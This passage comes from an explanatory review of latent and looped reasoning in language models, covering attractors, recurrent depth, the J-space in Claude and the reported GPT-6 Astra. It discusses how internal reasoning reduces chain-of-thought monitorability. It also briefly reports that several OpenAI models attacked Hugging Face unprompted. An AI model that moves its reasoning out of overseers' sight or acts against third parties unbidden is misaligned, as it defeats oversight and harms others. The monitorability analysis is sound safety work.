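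In Zou and colleagues' design, the model writes a marker to enter latent mode. A small added network then converts the last internal vector from each step into the next input. The model returns to text when this input is closer to the vector for an end marker than to any other token's vector. Each latent stretch lasts between 16 and 256 steps. On mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 170 latent steps per problem and the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 183, though these steps could be split into several stretches with text in between.

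The added network learns to produce vectors close to those of the tokens they replace. At first, the researchers trained the model with the correct token's vector as input at every latent step. In use, the model instead receives its own slightly wrong vector, which it never saw in training. Each error makes the next vector worse, for up to hundreds of steps. A model that reasons in words can also produce a wrong token, but that token is still an input it saw in training.

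Zou and colleagues addressed this by training the model on vectors it had produced. The 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 73.8 to 84.2 per cent. A model trained on the same solutions written as ordinary text scored 83.8 per cent. Some of the gain may have come from the additional training, but the result suggests a model can learn to cope with much of its own error without choosing tokens.

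The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, proper formatting and tool use. The table compares the resulting 14-billion-parameter model with the better of two text-only models of the same size that were also trained with reinforcement learning.

| Test | Text only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 87.4% | 88.2% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 43.3% | 45.8% |
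| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 54.0% | 55.1% |
| WebWalker (finding information on websites) | 40.5% | 49.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 10.0% | 16.0% |

The first three differences are smaller than the typical uncertainty Zou and colleagues report for these kinds of test, about 2 to 4 percentage points either way. The advantage on the last two is much clearer. Coconut, applied to the same starting model, scored only 61.2 per cent on MATH500.

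Across three model sizes, the hybrid design used 35.5 to 54.7 per cent fewer tokens and ran 1.8 to 2.6 times as fast as text-only reasoning. Zou and colleagues estimate that answering a million questions would cost $176 instead of $470 with the largest model, and $98 instead of $359 with the smallest. They priced each processor at $2.50 per hour and left out the cost of reading the question and using tools. A latent step still takes a full pass through the model, so most of the saving comes from needing fewer steps.

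The reward favoured neither mode, but the largest model did more of its reasoning in latent mode as training went on. This counts against the prediction that training will push models to reason entirely in tokens, at least when they can return to text for important steps.

### Rounding the same model's vectors

Zou and colleagues also changed the latent vectors of their trained models on MATH500. One change tested discretisation directly by replacing every latent vector with the nearest token's vector before feeding it back.

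| Change to each latent vector | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 88.2% |
| Round it to the nearest token's vector | 82.6% | 87.2% |
| Add noise half as long as the vector | 72.6% | 75.0% |
| Add noise twice as long as the vector | 66.4% | 70.2% |
| Replace it with a random token's vector | 41.2% | 44.6% |

Rounding lowered accuracy by 2 points (ten problems) in one model and 1 point (five problems) in the other. If small errors had been causing many wrong answers, rounding should have raised accuracy, so these models seem to get few problems wrong because of the kind of error that rounding removes.

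These models are an unusually favourable case because their training had already placed the vectors close to tokens. Rounding changed a vector by only about 20 per cent of its length, or an angle of about 11°. Their latent mode may therefore resemble silent writing more than free calculation with continuous values. The test doesn't show whether the token vectors are attractors, because the researchers did not push a vector away from a token and check whether the next steps corrected the error.

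The noise did more harm than its effect on the nearest token would suggest. In a vector with 4,000 components, noise half as long as the vector typically moves it by less than 1 per cent of its length in any one direction. The nearest token would usually stay the same, so rounding the noisy vector to that token should remove nearly all of the noise. Zou and colleagues tested noise and rounding separately, and testing them together would show how much of the 12- or 13-point loss rounding can prevent.

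The other comparisons differ widely in how long the models reasoned without choosing a token.

| System | Steps without choosing a token | Same model with and without discretisation |
|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 6 | On ProsQA, more latent steps gave higher accuracy |
| *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* | Hundreds | Ordinary tokens worked better after training with soft ones |
| *Geometric Latent Reasoning* | 5 or 10 | Continuous steps made solutions shorter |
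| State Stream Transformer V2 | Up to 4 passes | Both the model and its baseline chose tokens throughout |
| Hybrid Reasoning Agents | 16 to 256 per stretch | Rounding lowered accuracy by 1 or 2 points |

None of these results shows whether the effect of discretisation changes as the chain grows longer, as the argument about accumulating errors predicts. A good test would run the same model, with and without rounding, on longer and longer strings in a task such as parity, where every step is equally difficult. Comparing short and long solutions to ordinary mathematics problems would not settle the question, because problems that need more steps also tend to be harder in other ways. Researchers would also need to train a version with rounding, since Zeng and colleagues' small networks did worse when rounding began only after training.

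## Looped networks that settle on an answer

Models with recurrent depth can run far longer than Coconut without choosing a token. They repeat the same layers with a constant input, which is the textbook setting for an attractor. Each pass through the layers updates the state:

z ← f(z, x)

Here x is the input, z is the state, and f is the function the repeated layers compute. The residual, ‖f(z, x) − z‖, measures how much the next pass would change z. It is zero at a fixed point, so researchers use it to check whether a model has settled.

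Even a loop that updates a single number can settle, cycle or drift. Suppose f(z, x) = az + x, where x is 3 and z starts at 0.

| a | Successive states | Residual | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0, 3, 4.5, 5.25, 5.625 … | Halves each time | Settles at 6 |
| −1 | 0, 3, 0, 3, 0 … | Stays at 3 | Cycles |
| 1 | 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 … | Stays at 3 | Drifts |

Suppose each pass through a loop replaces the state x with ax + 3. When a is 0.5, every pass halves the distance to 6, so 6 is an attractor. When a is −1, 1.5 is a fixed point, but a state that starts anywhere else jumps back and forth around it forever. When a is 1, the state grows by 3 on every pass, so there is no fixed point. A real model's state contains thousands of numbers, so it can settle in some directions while it cycles or drifts in others.

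The loop also has to receive x on every pass. Otherwise, with a = 0.5, every state would shrink to zero and every question would get the same answer.

### Huginn, and running past the training depth

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) introduced Huginn, the first large language model of this kind. Huginn is the eight-layer University of Maryland model described earlier, with 3.5 billion parameters and trained on 800 billion tokens. During training, the number of passes varied at random, averaging about 32, and z started from random numbers each time. Huginn solved none of the GSM8K school mathematics problems with one pass, and between 35 and 42 per cent with 32 passes, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. However, it also wrote out its reasoning in tokens.

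An earlier training attempt shows that a loop can be stable but useless. The model learned to ignore the incoming state, so it predicted text as well after one pass as after 32.

In the successful model, the state settled for many tokens. For others it cycled, as with the "3" in a problem that begins "Claire makes a 3 egg omelette". For a few, such as the word "wrong" in one question, it kept drifting in one direction. Geiping and colleagues suggest the model could use this drift to count its passes. The same token produced the same kind of path regardless of the random starting state.

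Other looped models get worse if they run for more passes than they did in training. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that Ouro, a family of looped language models trained with at most four passes, performs worse with more than four. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) notes that extra passes also take time and memory, because each one runs through all the shared layers and standard software stores a separate set of activations for it.

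The decline is common but not universal. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models for 128 passes on GSM8K problems. Huginn, Parcae and a version of Llama converted to use loops all settled quickly, but Ouro, which does not receive its input again on each pass, kept drifting. In a settled loop, each layer still changes the vectors, but the state returns to the same value at the end of each complete pass.

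These models differ in many ways, so the researchers also trained small models that were nearly identical except for one number, ρ, which sets how much of the state each pass carries over directly, much like a in the one-number loop. They trained the models with up to 16 passes and then ran them for up to 128. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond the training depth. With ρ = 0.25, the state and predictions stayed steady. This is good evidence that instability can cause the decline, though Blayney and colleagues say it is unclear whether settling helps or restricts reasoning.

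In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tried to stabilise Ouro. Their method, STARS, estimates how much the next pass would enlarge a small change to the state, and penalises the model during training if the change grows. It also varies the number of passes. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems each version solved.

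| Version of Ouro-1.4B | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 75.2% | 58.2% |
| Further training on mathematics | 76.0% | 80.1% | 60.1% |
| Further training with STARS | 75.9% | 82.0% | 74.5% |

STARS removed more than half of the decline. The rest is harder to attribute to an unfamiliar number of passes, because this version had trained with one to 16. But on four-digit addition, a much smaller model trained with STARS gave the right answer every time, however many passes it made.

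Yang and colleagues also found that some designs keep the state within bounds but let it settle on wrong answers. Extra passes help only if the model has an attractor at the right answer and reaches it.

### Equilibrium Reasoners

In *Equilibrium Reasoners*, Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) train a looped network in which each puzzle creates its own landscape. Training aims to put a valley at the puzzle's solution so that the network settles there, whereas the valleys in Hopfield's network are stored patterns. They tested the network on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of hard Sudoku puzzles, and on mazes of 30 × 30 cells, counting an answer as correct only if every cell was right.

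The researchers started with a feedforward network, which uses each of its 42 layers once. It solved 93.8 per cent of its training puzzles but only 2.6 per cent of new ones, so it had memorised examples without learning a general method. They then made a series of changes, and each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Change | New Sudoku puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 42 separate layers | 2.6% |
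| Two layers, repeated 21 times | 32.6% |
| 16 times as many repetitions, with adjustments to the model along the way | 74.7% |
| Two parts of the state, updated at different rates | 76.5% |
| A learned rule for when to stop during training | 84.8% |
| Random starting states | 86.0% |
| A little noise in the state during training | 86.4% |
| 64 iterations at test time instead of 16 | 93.0% |
| 128 runs from different starting states | 99.8% |

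Repeating two layers 21 times takes as much computation as using 42 separate layers, but needs only about a twentieth of the parameters. Much of the later gain came from how the researchers trained long runs. After each stretch of a run, they checked the model's answer and adjusted the model before continuing from the state it had reached.

Each iteration in this design is 42 layers deep, and training used at most 16 iterations. The 99.8 per cent comes from 128 separate runs of 64 iterations each, rather than from one long run. In single runs on a related set called Sudoku-Lite, accuracy rose from 84.3 per cent with 16 iterations to 90.9 with 64, 94.6 with 256 and 96.1 with 1,024. The longest runs went through about 43,000 layers before producing an answer.

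Hundreds of passes without a token did not fail on these puzzles, contrary to the prediction in the telephone essay. More than 95 per cent of the puzzles solved after 16 iterations must still have been solved after 1,024, even assuming that every puzzle wrong after 1,024 had been right after 16. Most puzzles did not need such long runs. With a learned stopping rule, the model solved 95.3 per cent of the puzzles using an average of 59 iterations out of a possible 1,024.

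Across different numbers of iterations and starting states, smaller residuals went with fewer mistakes. A small residual can mislead, though. If a is 0.99 in the one-number loop, the attractor is at 300. A state of 290 changes by only 0.1 on the next pass, so it looks nearly settled although it is still 10 away. Huang and colleagues give the general rule for states in a stable basin:

distance to the attractor ≤ residual / (1 − L),

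where L is the largest factor by which a pass can multiply the distance between two states in the basin, and must be below 1.

The attractor may also be a wrong answer. When the model was trained without random starts and noise, choosing the run with the smallest residual could be less accurate than taking a majority vote among the runs. With both added to training, it was at least as accurate. How well the residual indicates correctness therefore depends on how the model was trained.

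### Why random starting states help

Earlier models of this type always began from the same state, so training shaped the landscape only around the paths that led from there. Huang and colleagues drew a new starting state for each run. The model then had to reach the solution from many different states, which favours a wide basin around it. Random starts helped more on mazes than on Sudoku. They raised maze accuracy from 44.9 to 68.6 per cent, and adding noise during training raised it to 82.2.

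Random starts also give the model several attempts at a puzzle. If only 5 per cent of starting states lie in the correct basin, a single run has a 5 per cent chance of success, but the chance that at least one of 128 runs succeeds is 99.9 per cent. The model still has to identify the successful run, which is why the link between residuals and correctness matters. More attempts don't help if no attractor corresponds to the solution. In the experiments, they also helped little until each run had about four iterations to approach an attractor.

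Noise damaged the stored value in the 100-step calculation, but in a search for an unknown answer, a little noise can push the state out of a shallow basin around a wrong answer before it settles there.

### What the other designs stabilise

Three other designs from 2026 also aim to make long loops reliable. *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) and *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues, 2026) both run their models until the residual is small. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* instead averages the model's outputs across the loop's steps, so the state can keep moving. The table compares all three with STARS.

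| Design | What it stabilises | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| STARS (Yang and colleagues) | The response of each pass to small changes | Addition and mathematics problems |
| Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad | The vector that the model decodes into its output | Ordinary text, Sudoku and mazes |
| Movahedi and colleagues | The state as a whole | Sudoku, mazes, visual puzzles and sequences of reorderings |
| *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* | The average output | Sudoku and mazes |

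In Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad's language models, an ordinary transformer proposes a vector for the next token, and a smaller network refines it in a loop. When the loop received the proposal on every pass, 99.7 per cent of tokens settled within the permitted number of steps, compared with 12.4 per cent when it received the proposal only at the start.

The largest model, with 770 million parameters, scored slightly higher on a group of standard tests than an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion. After training, however, the loop made almost no difference, because the first network had learned to produce vectors very close to the fixed point. This reduces the compute needed to run the model, but it also means that these language tests provide little evidence about long latent reasoning.

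Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad report that a version with 27 million parameters solved 91.4 per cent of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme. Movahedi and colleagues got only 71.4 per cent when they tried to reproduce this result. Their own model, with 7 million parameters, solved 94.2 per cent without multiple starts.

Movahedi and colleagues also address cycling by having their model move only part of the way towards each new state if the residual stops shrinking. In the one-number loop with a = −1, moving halfway takes the state from 0 straight to the fixed point at 1.5. Smaller steps do not help the drifting loop with a = 1, because it has no fixed point.

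*Invariant-Measure Reasoners* starts from the observation that some runs of Equilibrium Reasoners never settle. In a released version of that model, these made up 4.1 per cent of Sudoku runs and 14.7 per cent of maze runs. In most of them, the answer was still changing at the end, sometimes alternating between a right answer and a wrong one.

Averaging the scores from several states can keep the answer from changing even while the state keeps changing. Suppose a run repeats a cycle of three states, and in one Sudoku cell the digit 7 gets scores of 2, 2 and −1 while the digit 4 gets 0, 0 and 1. A model that uses only its latest state answers 7, 7, 4 and then repeats. The average scores are 1 for the 7 and 0.33 for the 4, so a model that uses the average settles on 7. The method's name comes from the mathematics of such cycles, where the long-run share of time that the state spends in each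 place is called an invariant measure because it stays the same after another pass.

In one setting, about half the runs of models trained this way never settled, though the share varied widely between training attempts. About 98 per cent of the unsettled runs still gave a steady, correct answer. The recurrent layers had to learn to work with averaging. When the researchers retrained only the output stage of an existing Sudoku model, most of its unsettled runs gave steady but wrong answers.

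### Stable answers and stable steps

In a Sudoku model, the attractor is the finished grid. Intermediate states should not be attractors, because the input never changes and a loop that settled on a half-finished grid would stay there. The argument from brains concerns a different kind of stability, in which each intermediate result must last until the next step has used it and then be replaced, as in the branching channels proposed for the prefrontal cortex.

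Training from random starting states teaches a model to reach the same final state from any of them. This keeps the starting state from affecting the answer, but it also erases whatever information that state contained. A memory has to preserve that information. The parity network, for example, needs two attractors for the same input, and its previous state has to determine which one it reaches.

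Huginn normally begins each token from a new random state. When Geiping and colleagues let it begin from the final state of the previous token, it settled one or two passes sooner. But if the starting state does not affect where the loop ends up, it cannot carry an intermediate result from one token to the next, and the result has to be passed through the text or the stored activations. Huginn's reasoning on school mathematics is thus a series of short latent calculations with a token after each one, and its scores do not measure how well it could reason through a long chain without tokens.

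The puzzle results still show that errors don't have to build up in a long continuous calculation. If a Sudoku run temporarily favours a 7 where the solution has a 4, the 7 conflicts with the clues, and later iterations can correct it. When many starting states lead to the same solution and the network then stays there, that solution behaves like a discrete attractor in a vector space. Training can therefore produce, without tokens, the kind of clean-up that small recurrent networks rarely learned from short strings.

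The model can make this correction because it can compare its current grid with the puzzle's clues on every pass. A model can't check an intermediate result in a long calculation this way unless its state also keeps the information used to compute that result.

Movahedi and colleagues come closest to testing stable steps. Their model combined a series of reorderings of five objects, the same task described earlier. After training on series of 32 reorderings, it was about 98 per cent accurate on series of 128 when the task used half of the 120 possible reorderings, and 99 per cent when it used all of them. It also used more passes for longer series. Since the model has a separate vector for each position in the series, it could hold every running arrangement at once. A state in which each arrangement followed correctly from the one before would be a fixed point, so the steps would be stable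 as parts of a single answer.

Stability does not explain the whole result. An earlier looped model, TRM, improved from 46 to 91 per cent on one of the same two tests and from 39 to 97 per cent on the other when the researchers added a layer that combines information from neighbouring positions. Such a layer suits a task where each arrangement depends on the previous one.

Holding all the steps at once also requires a large enough state. The main part of the Sudoku model's state has about 500 numbers for each of the 81 cells, and the number of cells never changes. Someone working on a proof does not know in advance how many intermediate results it will need, or which ones. A model with a fixed-size state would eventually have to discard some results or store them elsewhere, such as in written tokens, where the storage space grows as the chain gets longer.

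Puzzle models also learn one narrow task, and small changes to it can make them fail. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* includes tests of an older looped network trained on 9 × 9 mazes with only one way out of the starting cell. The test mazes measured up to 99 × 99, and after 5,000 passes the network had solved every one with a single way out, including those larger than 9 × 9. When there were three ways out, it gave a steady, correct answer for only about 25 per cent of the mazes. Retraining its output stage to use averages raised this to 28 per cent, but also raised the share of steady wrong answers from 58 to 70 per cent.

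## What large deployed models show

The looped networks that settled on finished grids each learned a single kind of puzzle. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic deploy much larger models that work on almost any text. A standard transformer uses each layer only once per token, which gives a state little time to settle. Some layers might still pull similar states together, and researchers have begun to look for evidence that they do.

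### Words the model has not written

The most detailed evidence comes from Claude, Anthropic's language model. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that people can describe some of what their brains do and use it for deliberate reasoning, but can't do this with most brain activity. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked whether Claude has a similar division in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

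They started from the effect of small changes. If you slightly alter a model's internal vector at some layer, the vectors after the last layer change too, both at that position in the text and at later ones. The researchers calculated this effect for 1,000 samples of text and averaged it:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer,

where h_layer is the vector at one layer and h_final is the vector after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Multiplying an internal vector by J, and then converting the result into token scores as the model does with its final vectors, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. A high score for "spider" means that the vector tends to make the model write "spider" at some point, though perhaps not next.

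Each token thus has its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of all sums of positive multiples of a few of these directions, usually at most 25. It accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's internal vectors.

This small part mattered a great deal for reasoning. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model must first identify the animal as a spider. The word "spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although it appears in neither the question nor the answer. Exchanging the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the internal vectors changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

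Claude Opus 4.5 can also calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing out any steps. 21 became the highest-scoring token about 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. An ordinary transformer therefore already does short latent calculations in a single pass.

Next, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the J-space's ten most active directions at every position over a range of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to write next. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero. The model's predictions for ordinary text changed much less at most positions, and it still wrote fluently. It also classified the sentiment of text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

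However, reasoning and fluency were only partly separable. Translation, summarising and sonnet writing also got much worse, falling well below the level of an intact Haiku 4.5. In ordinary passages, the altered model tended to lose details it had to infer from context, such as a botanist's nationality, and to continue with something plausible but generic.

Removing the J-space's contents hurt the model's performance on school mathematics far less when it wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that writing lets the model store in its text what it would otherwise have to hold in the J-space. Tokens therefore serve as a memory, which would be useful even if the internal vectors had no errors to remove.

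### A method that starts from the vocabulary

These experiments are weak evidence that Claude thinks in words, because the method could hardly have detected anything else. It assigns a direction to each token, so a concept without a token of its own has no direction in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe extensions for multi-token words and phrases.

They also tested whether the word-like part of a concept affects the model's answers more than the rest. Without using J, they estimated the model's representation of an unspoken concept, such as China, by averaging its internal vectors over prompts that imply the concept in different ways. About 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in these estimates lay in the J-space. Yet swapping that part changed the answer as intended for 61 per cent of 90 questions, compared with 28 per cent for the much larger remainder.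 When the researchers swapped the remainder but held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, the success rate fell to 6 per cent.

For these questions, then, the answers depend mostly on the word-like part. But every question involved a concept with a short name. A half-solved Sudoku grid or a running arrangement of five objects has no such name, and the experiments do not show how a model would represent it. Numbers do have short names, yet swapping number words often failed to change the answer. Either the model calculates with small numbers outside the J-space, or its working representation of "three" does not line up with the direction for the token "three".

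Word-like contents are not necessarily discrete either. A vector can contain slightly more or less of "spider", and the definition of the J-space does not restrict the amount to discrete values.

### Signs of settling within a pass

Rounding seems to happen at one point in the forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and completed them with a blend of two countries' input vectors. They gradually varied the proportions of the blend and measured where the resulting state lay on the line between the states produced by each country alone. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

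In the early layers, the state roughly followed the proportions, so a blend with 60 per cent of one country lay about 60 per cent of the way towards it. From about 38 per cent of the way through the model, the state lay close to one country or the other, and a small change in the blend near a threshold made it switch. Blends of 90 and 95 per cent would therefore have nearly the same state. Choosing a token also removes such differences, but the layers had removed most of them well before that step.

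This is the closest thing to a discrete attractor in these experiments, but important evidence is missing. The researchers blended an input and let the model process it, but they did not disturb an intermediate result to see whether later layers would repair it. The switch also stayed about equally sharp in the remaining layers, whereas repeatedly applying the same restoring step would usually make it sharper each time.

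The comparison with the brain has a similar gap. Global workspace theory predicts a sudden, all-or-none commitment to one interpretation, which it attributes to signals circulating between brain regions. A standard transformer passes information up through its layers without circulating it. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) find several close parallels between the J-space and the brain's workspace, discuss their limits and propose further tests.

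Two researchers disturbed the internal vector of Llama 3.1 8B in the middle of a pass. They treated the model's 32 layers as 64 steps in time, since each layer updates the vector twice. They moved the vector to various points on a plane formed by the two directions in which it varied most, then let the remaining layers run. After a disturbance in the early layers, the vector usually moved back towards its normal path but did not reach it by the end of the pass. After a disturbance halfway up or later, it moved in a consistent direction that did not lead back.

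The early layers may therefore correct some errors, at least on this plane. The vectors also grow longer as they pass through the layers. If a vector grows from a length of 20 to 100, an uncorrected displacement of 10 goes from half the vector's length to a tenth of it. So a model can tolerate a small disturbance without having an attractor.

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, looked at slower changes. They recorded the final internal vector after each sentence of written reasoning, which gave about 40,000 transitions from eight models. They described these with several sets of rules, which they call regimes. In simplified form,

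next state = current state + Mₖ × current state + bₖ + noise,

where the matrix Mₖ and the vector bₖ depend on the current regime k. With four regimes, the equation predicted 68 per cent of the variation in new transitions, compared with 51 per cent for a single set of rules. Regimes fitted to one model carried over fairly well to another task but less well to other models. When Carson and Reisizadeh fitted them to Llama-2-70B on school mathematics, for instance, they predicted 73 per cent of the variation in that model's states on the same task, 65 per cent on a different task, and only 48 per cent when Mistral-7B did the mathematics.

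Carson and Reisizadeh compare the regimes to wells in a landscape, but a good fit with four regimes does not establish four attractors. The regimes may only reflect that a model changes its internal vectors differently when it breaks down a problem than when it states the answer. The researchers did not disturb the model's state to see whether it would return. They also discarded the smallest transitions as jitter, although a state that had settled into an attractor would produce such small changes. And since the models wrote text throughout, the text itself could have kept a regime going.

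Other writers use "attractor" even more loosely, for outputs that a model keeps producing, such as "7" whenever someone asks for a random number. This repetition shows that the model's probability distribution over tokens favours "7", but not whether its internal state returns to anything after a disturbance.

### How deep Astra is

Developers can change where reasoning happens before this question is settled. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, uses recurrent depth. Hashim notes that the report relied on an anonymous source. According to Dong Jing's Chinese summary for Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI's new model "Astra"*, the technique gives Astra the reasoning ability of a much larger model without many more parameters. OpenAI reportedly limited the number of loops to keep the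 chain of thought visible.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's depth "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", but did not deny the use of recurrence. Phoenix's Chinese report on the reply, *OpenAI's chief scientist responds* (2026), makes clear that he meant the depth of the computation graph, which is the number of operations that must run one after another between input and output. This measure counts repeated layers each time the model uses them, so it includes any depth added by looping.

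Safety researchers use a closely related quantity called opaque serial depth, which is the longest chain of dependent operations that a model can carry out without passing through something people can read. For an ordinary transformer, this is roughly the number of layers.

*Computational depth is all you need* (Vegesna and Dahal, 2026) reports that leading models have about 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years earlier. If GPT-4 also had about 100 layers, Astra's computation is at most about 200 layers deep. Korbak and colleagues' point about long chains of dependent steps would still apply to Astra, though the limit would be up to twice as high.

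How much reasoning fits into the extra layers depends on the problem. In Opus 4.5's calculation, the second intermediate result came about 8 per cent of the model's depth later than the first. The J-space has meaningful contents between about 38 and 92 per cent of the depth. At that pace, it would have room for about seven steps, or about 13 if these layers were doubled. This rough guess from one calculation suggests that Astra would still have to write down intermediate results in any long chain of dependent steps.

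The gain can be much larger if a model can do many operations in parallel. When it adds numbers in pairs, going from 10 rounds to 20 raises the limit from 1,024 numbers to about a million, if its vectors can hold them all. But Vegesna and Dahal point out that many transformer layers contribute very little, so doubling the number of layers may not double the useful depth.

Raschka (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that Astra scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of logic puzzles, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. The two models differ in many ways, so comparing them cannot show how much of the improvement came from the loops.

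### More reasoning without a chain of thought

A model can also do more reasoning inside each pass without any change to its architecture. In November 2026, Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to the architecture also help (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*).

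Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token that actually comes next. If p is always one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Predicting the number of legs on the animal that spins webs requires a hidden intermediate step, so training a model to predict text better can also train it to reason within a pass.

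*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) presents OpenAI's measurements showing that perplexity is still falling on code the models had not seen in training. The measurements run from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased model. They cover later models than the September reports on Astra, but they only show how well the models predict code and don't show how often the models repeat their layers.

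draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence from several developers that lower perplexity goes with greater ability to work without written reasoning, and argues that looping can add to this ability. The most specific figures come from a weak source, Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), a satirical summary of the post written by an AI. It gives an estimate that OpenAI's unreleased model can do tasks that take a person about 25 minutes without any visible reasoning, with a range from 15 to 50 minutes. It also puts Astra far above the level that its perplexity alone would predict from earlier models.

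Even if these figures are right, we can infer little from them about the length of the chains involved. A person who needs 7.5 seconds for each addition takes about 25 minutes to add 200 numbers, but a model that repeatedly adds them in pairs, with all the pairs done at the same time, needs only eight rounds. Tasks that take people a long time because they involve a lot of work may need much less depth than tasks in which every step depends on the one before.

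Pachocki's reply about Astra fits the study he and his colleagues published two months later. Reece (2026), in *Astra*, quotes him as writing that the usefulness of reading chains of thought was declining "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". A developer could keep every token of the chain of thought and still find that each new model does more of its reasoning in the vectors between tokens.

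The forecast that models will keep reasoning in tokens can therefore be technically correct even if much of the reasoning happens internally. A model might write only the results of long internal calculations, or write a full explanation after it has already worked out the answer. OpenAI's study shows that models can now do more without written steps, but not how much of this ability they use when they are free to write.

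### Why developers might keep tokens

Most discussions of whether developers will abandon tokens contain little about noise. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, which appeared before Astra, focuses mainly on training, cost, the value of readable reasoning, and how much information tokens lose.

Training favours tokens over internal vectors as the input to each step because the correct tokens are already in the training text. In a document of 8,000 tokens, the model can practise predicting all 8,000 at the same time. If each position also needed the last internal vector from the position before it, the model would have to work through the document one position at a time, and chips built for parallel calculation would be idle much of the time.

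Recurrent depth largely avoids this problem. A model that repeats its layers four times can still process all 8,000 positions together, so it needs four passes through those layers instead of 8,000. This may be why the first reported use of latent reasoning in a leading deployed model involves recurrent depth, although vector feedback has received more attention in the debate about neuralese.

Vector feedback is also less of a handicap in reinforcement learning, where a model generates its own solutions and learns from the successful ones. The model has to generate these solutions one step at a time whether it uses tokens or vectors. *13 Arguments* therefore lists the growing share of reinforcement learning in training as a reason to expect a transition.

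Text also has an advantage as training data, because people have written down countless explanations, proofs and worked solutions, while no comparable collection of useful internal vectors exists. A model that reasons in tokens can start by imitating this material, whereas Coconut needed a special series of training stages and gave larger models little benefit. *13 Arguments* suggests that written reasoning may be good enough to keep developers from moving away from it, because the first models to abandon it would probably perform worse before they improved.

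In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) describes efficiency as the attraction of recurrent depth at a time when many businesses complain about the price of the best models. Vegesna and Dahal estimate that greater depth made their own models 1.6 times as efficient to train at 10²⁰ operations, and project that this will rise to 3.1 times at 10²⁶. The projection is much less certain because it extrapolates to a million times as much compute.

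A model that goes through all its layers twice for every token also takes about twice as long per token, so a reply that used to need 1,000 tokens arrives sooner only if the model can manage with fewer than about 500. Zou and colleagues' hybrid agents shortened their reasoning by about that much, but a model writing a long document for a user cannot leave out half of it. Some variants could save time by looping only on difficult tokens.

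Developers use readable reasoning to find out why a model failed, and overseers use it to investigate accidents. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to reconstruct what had happened.

If OpenAI did limit Astra's loops to keep its reasoning readable, this value has already influenced a design. But such restraint is hard to maintain when competitors might gain from giving it up. Several safety experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which other companies might follow and extend. According to Dong's summary, researchers at all the major laboratories were already discussing the technique.

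### What has happened to the forecasts

*13 Arguments* cited the failure to make latent reasoning work at scale, despite years of effort, as evidence against a transition to it. Astra weakens this argument. A leading developer has apparently found some recurrent depth worthwhile in a deployed product, so the obstacles to that design were not prohibitive.

But Astra differs from the models in the boldest forecasts. In AI 2027, a fictional company gives its model a neuralese memory in March 2027, which lets it carry long trains of thought in vectors instead of text. Astra reportedly repeats layers before each token and still writes a chain of thought. If its depth is less than twice GPT-4's, it is only slightly closer to the model in the scenario than GPT-4 was.

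Leading models still reason in tokens, as the telephone essay predicted, but the evidence from developers does not support its explanation. OpenAI reportedly restricted the loops to keep the reasoning visible, and nothing in Pachocki's reply suggests that the company had reached a depth at which errors became unmanageable.

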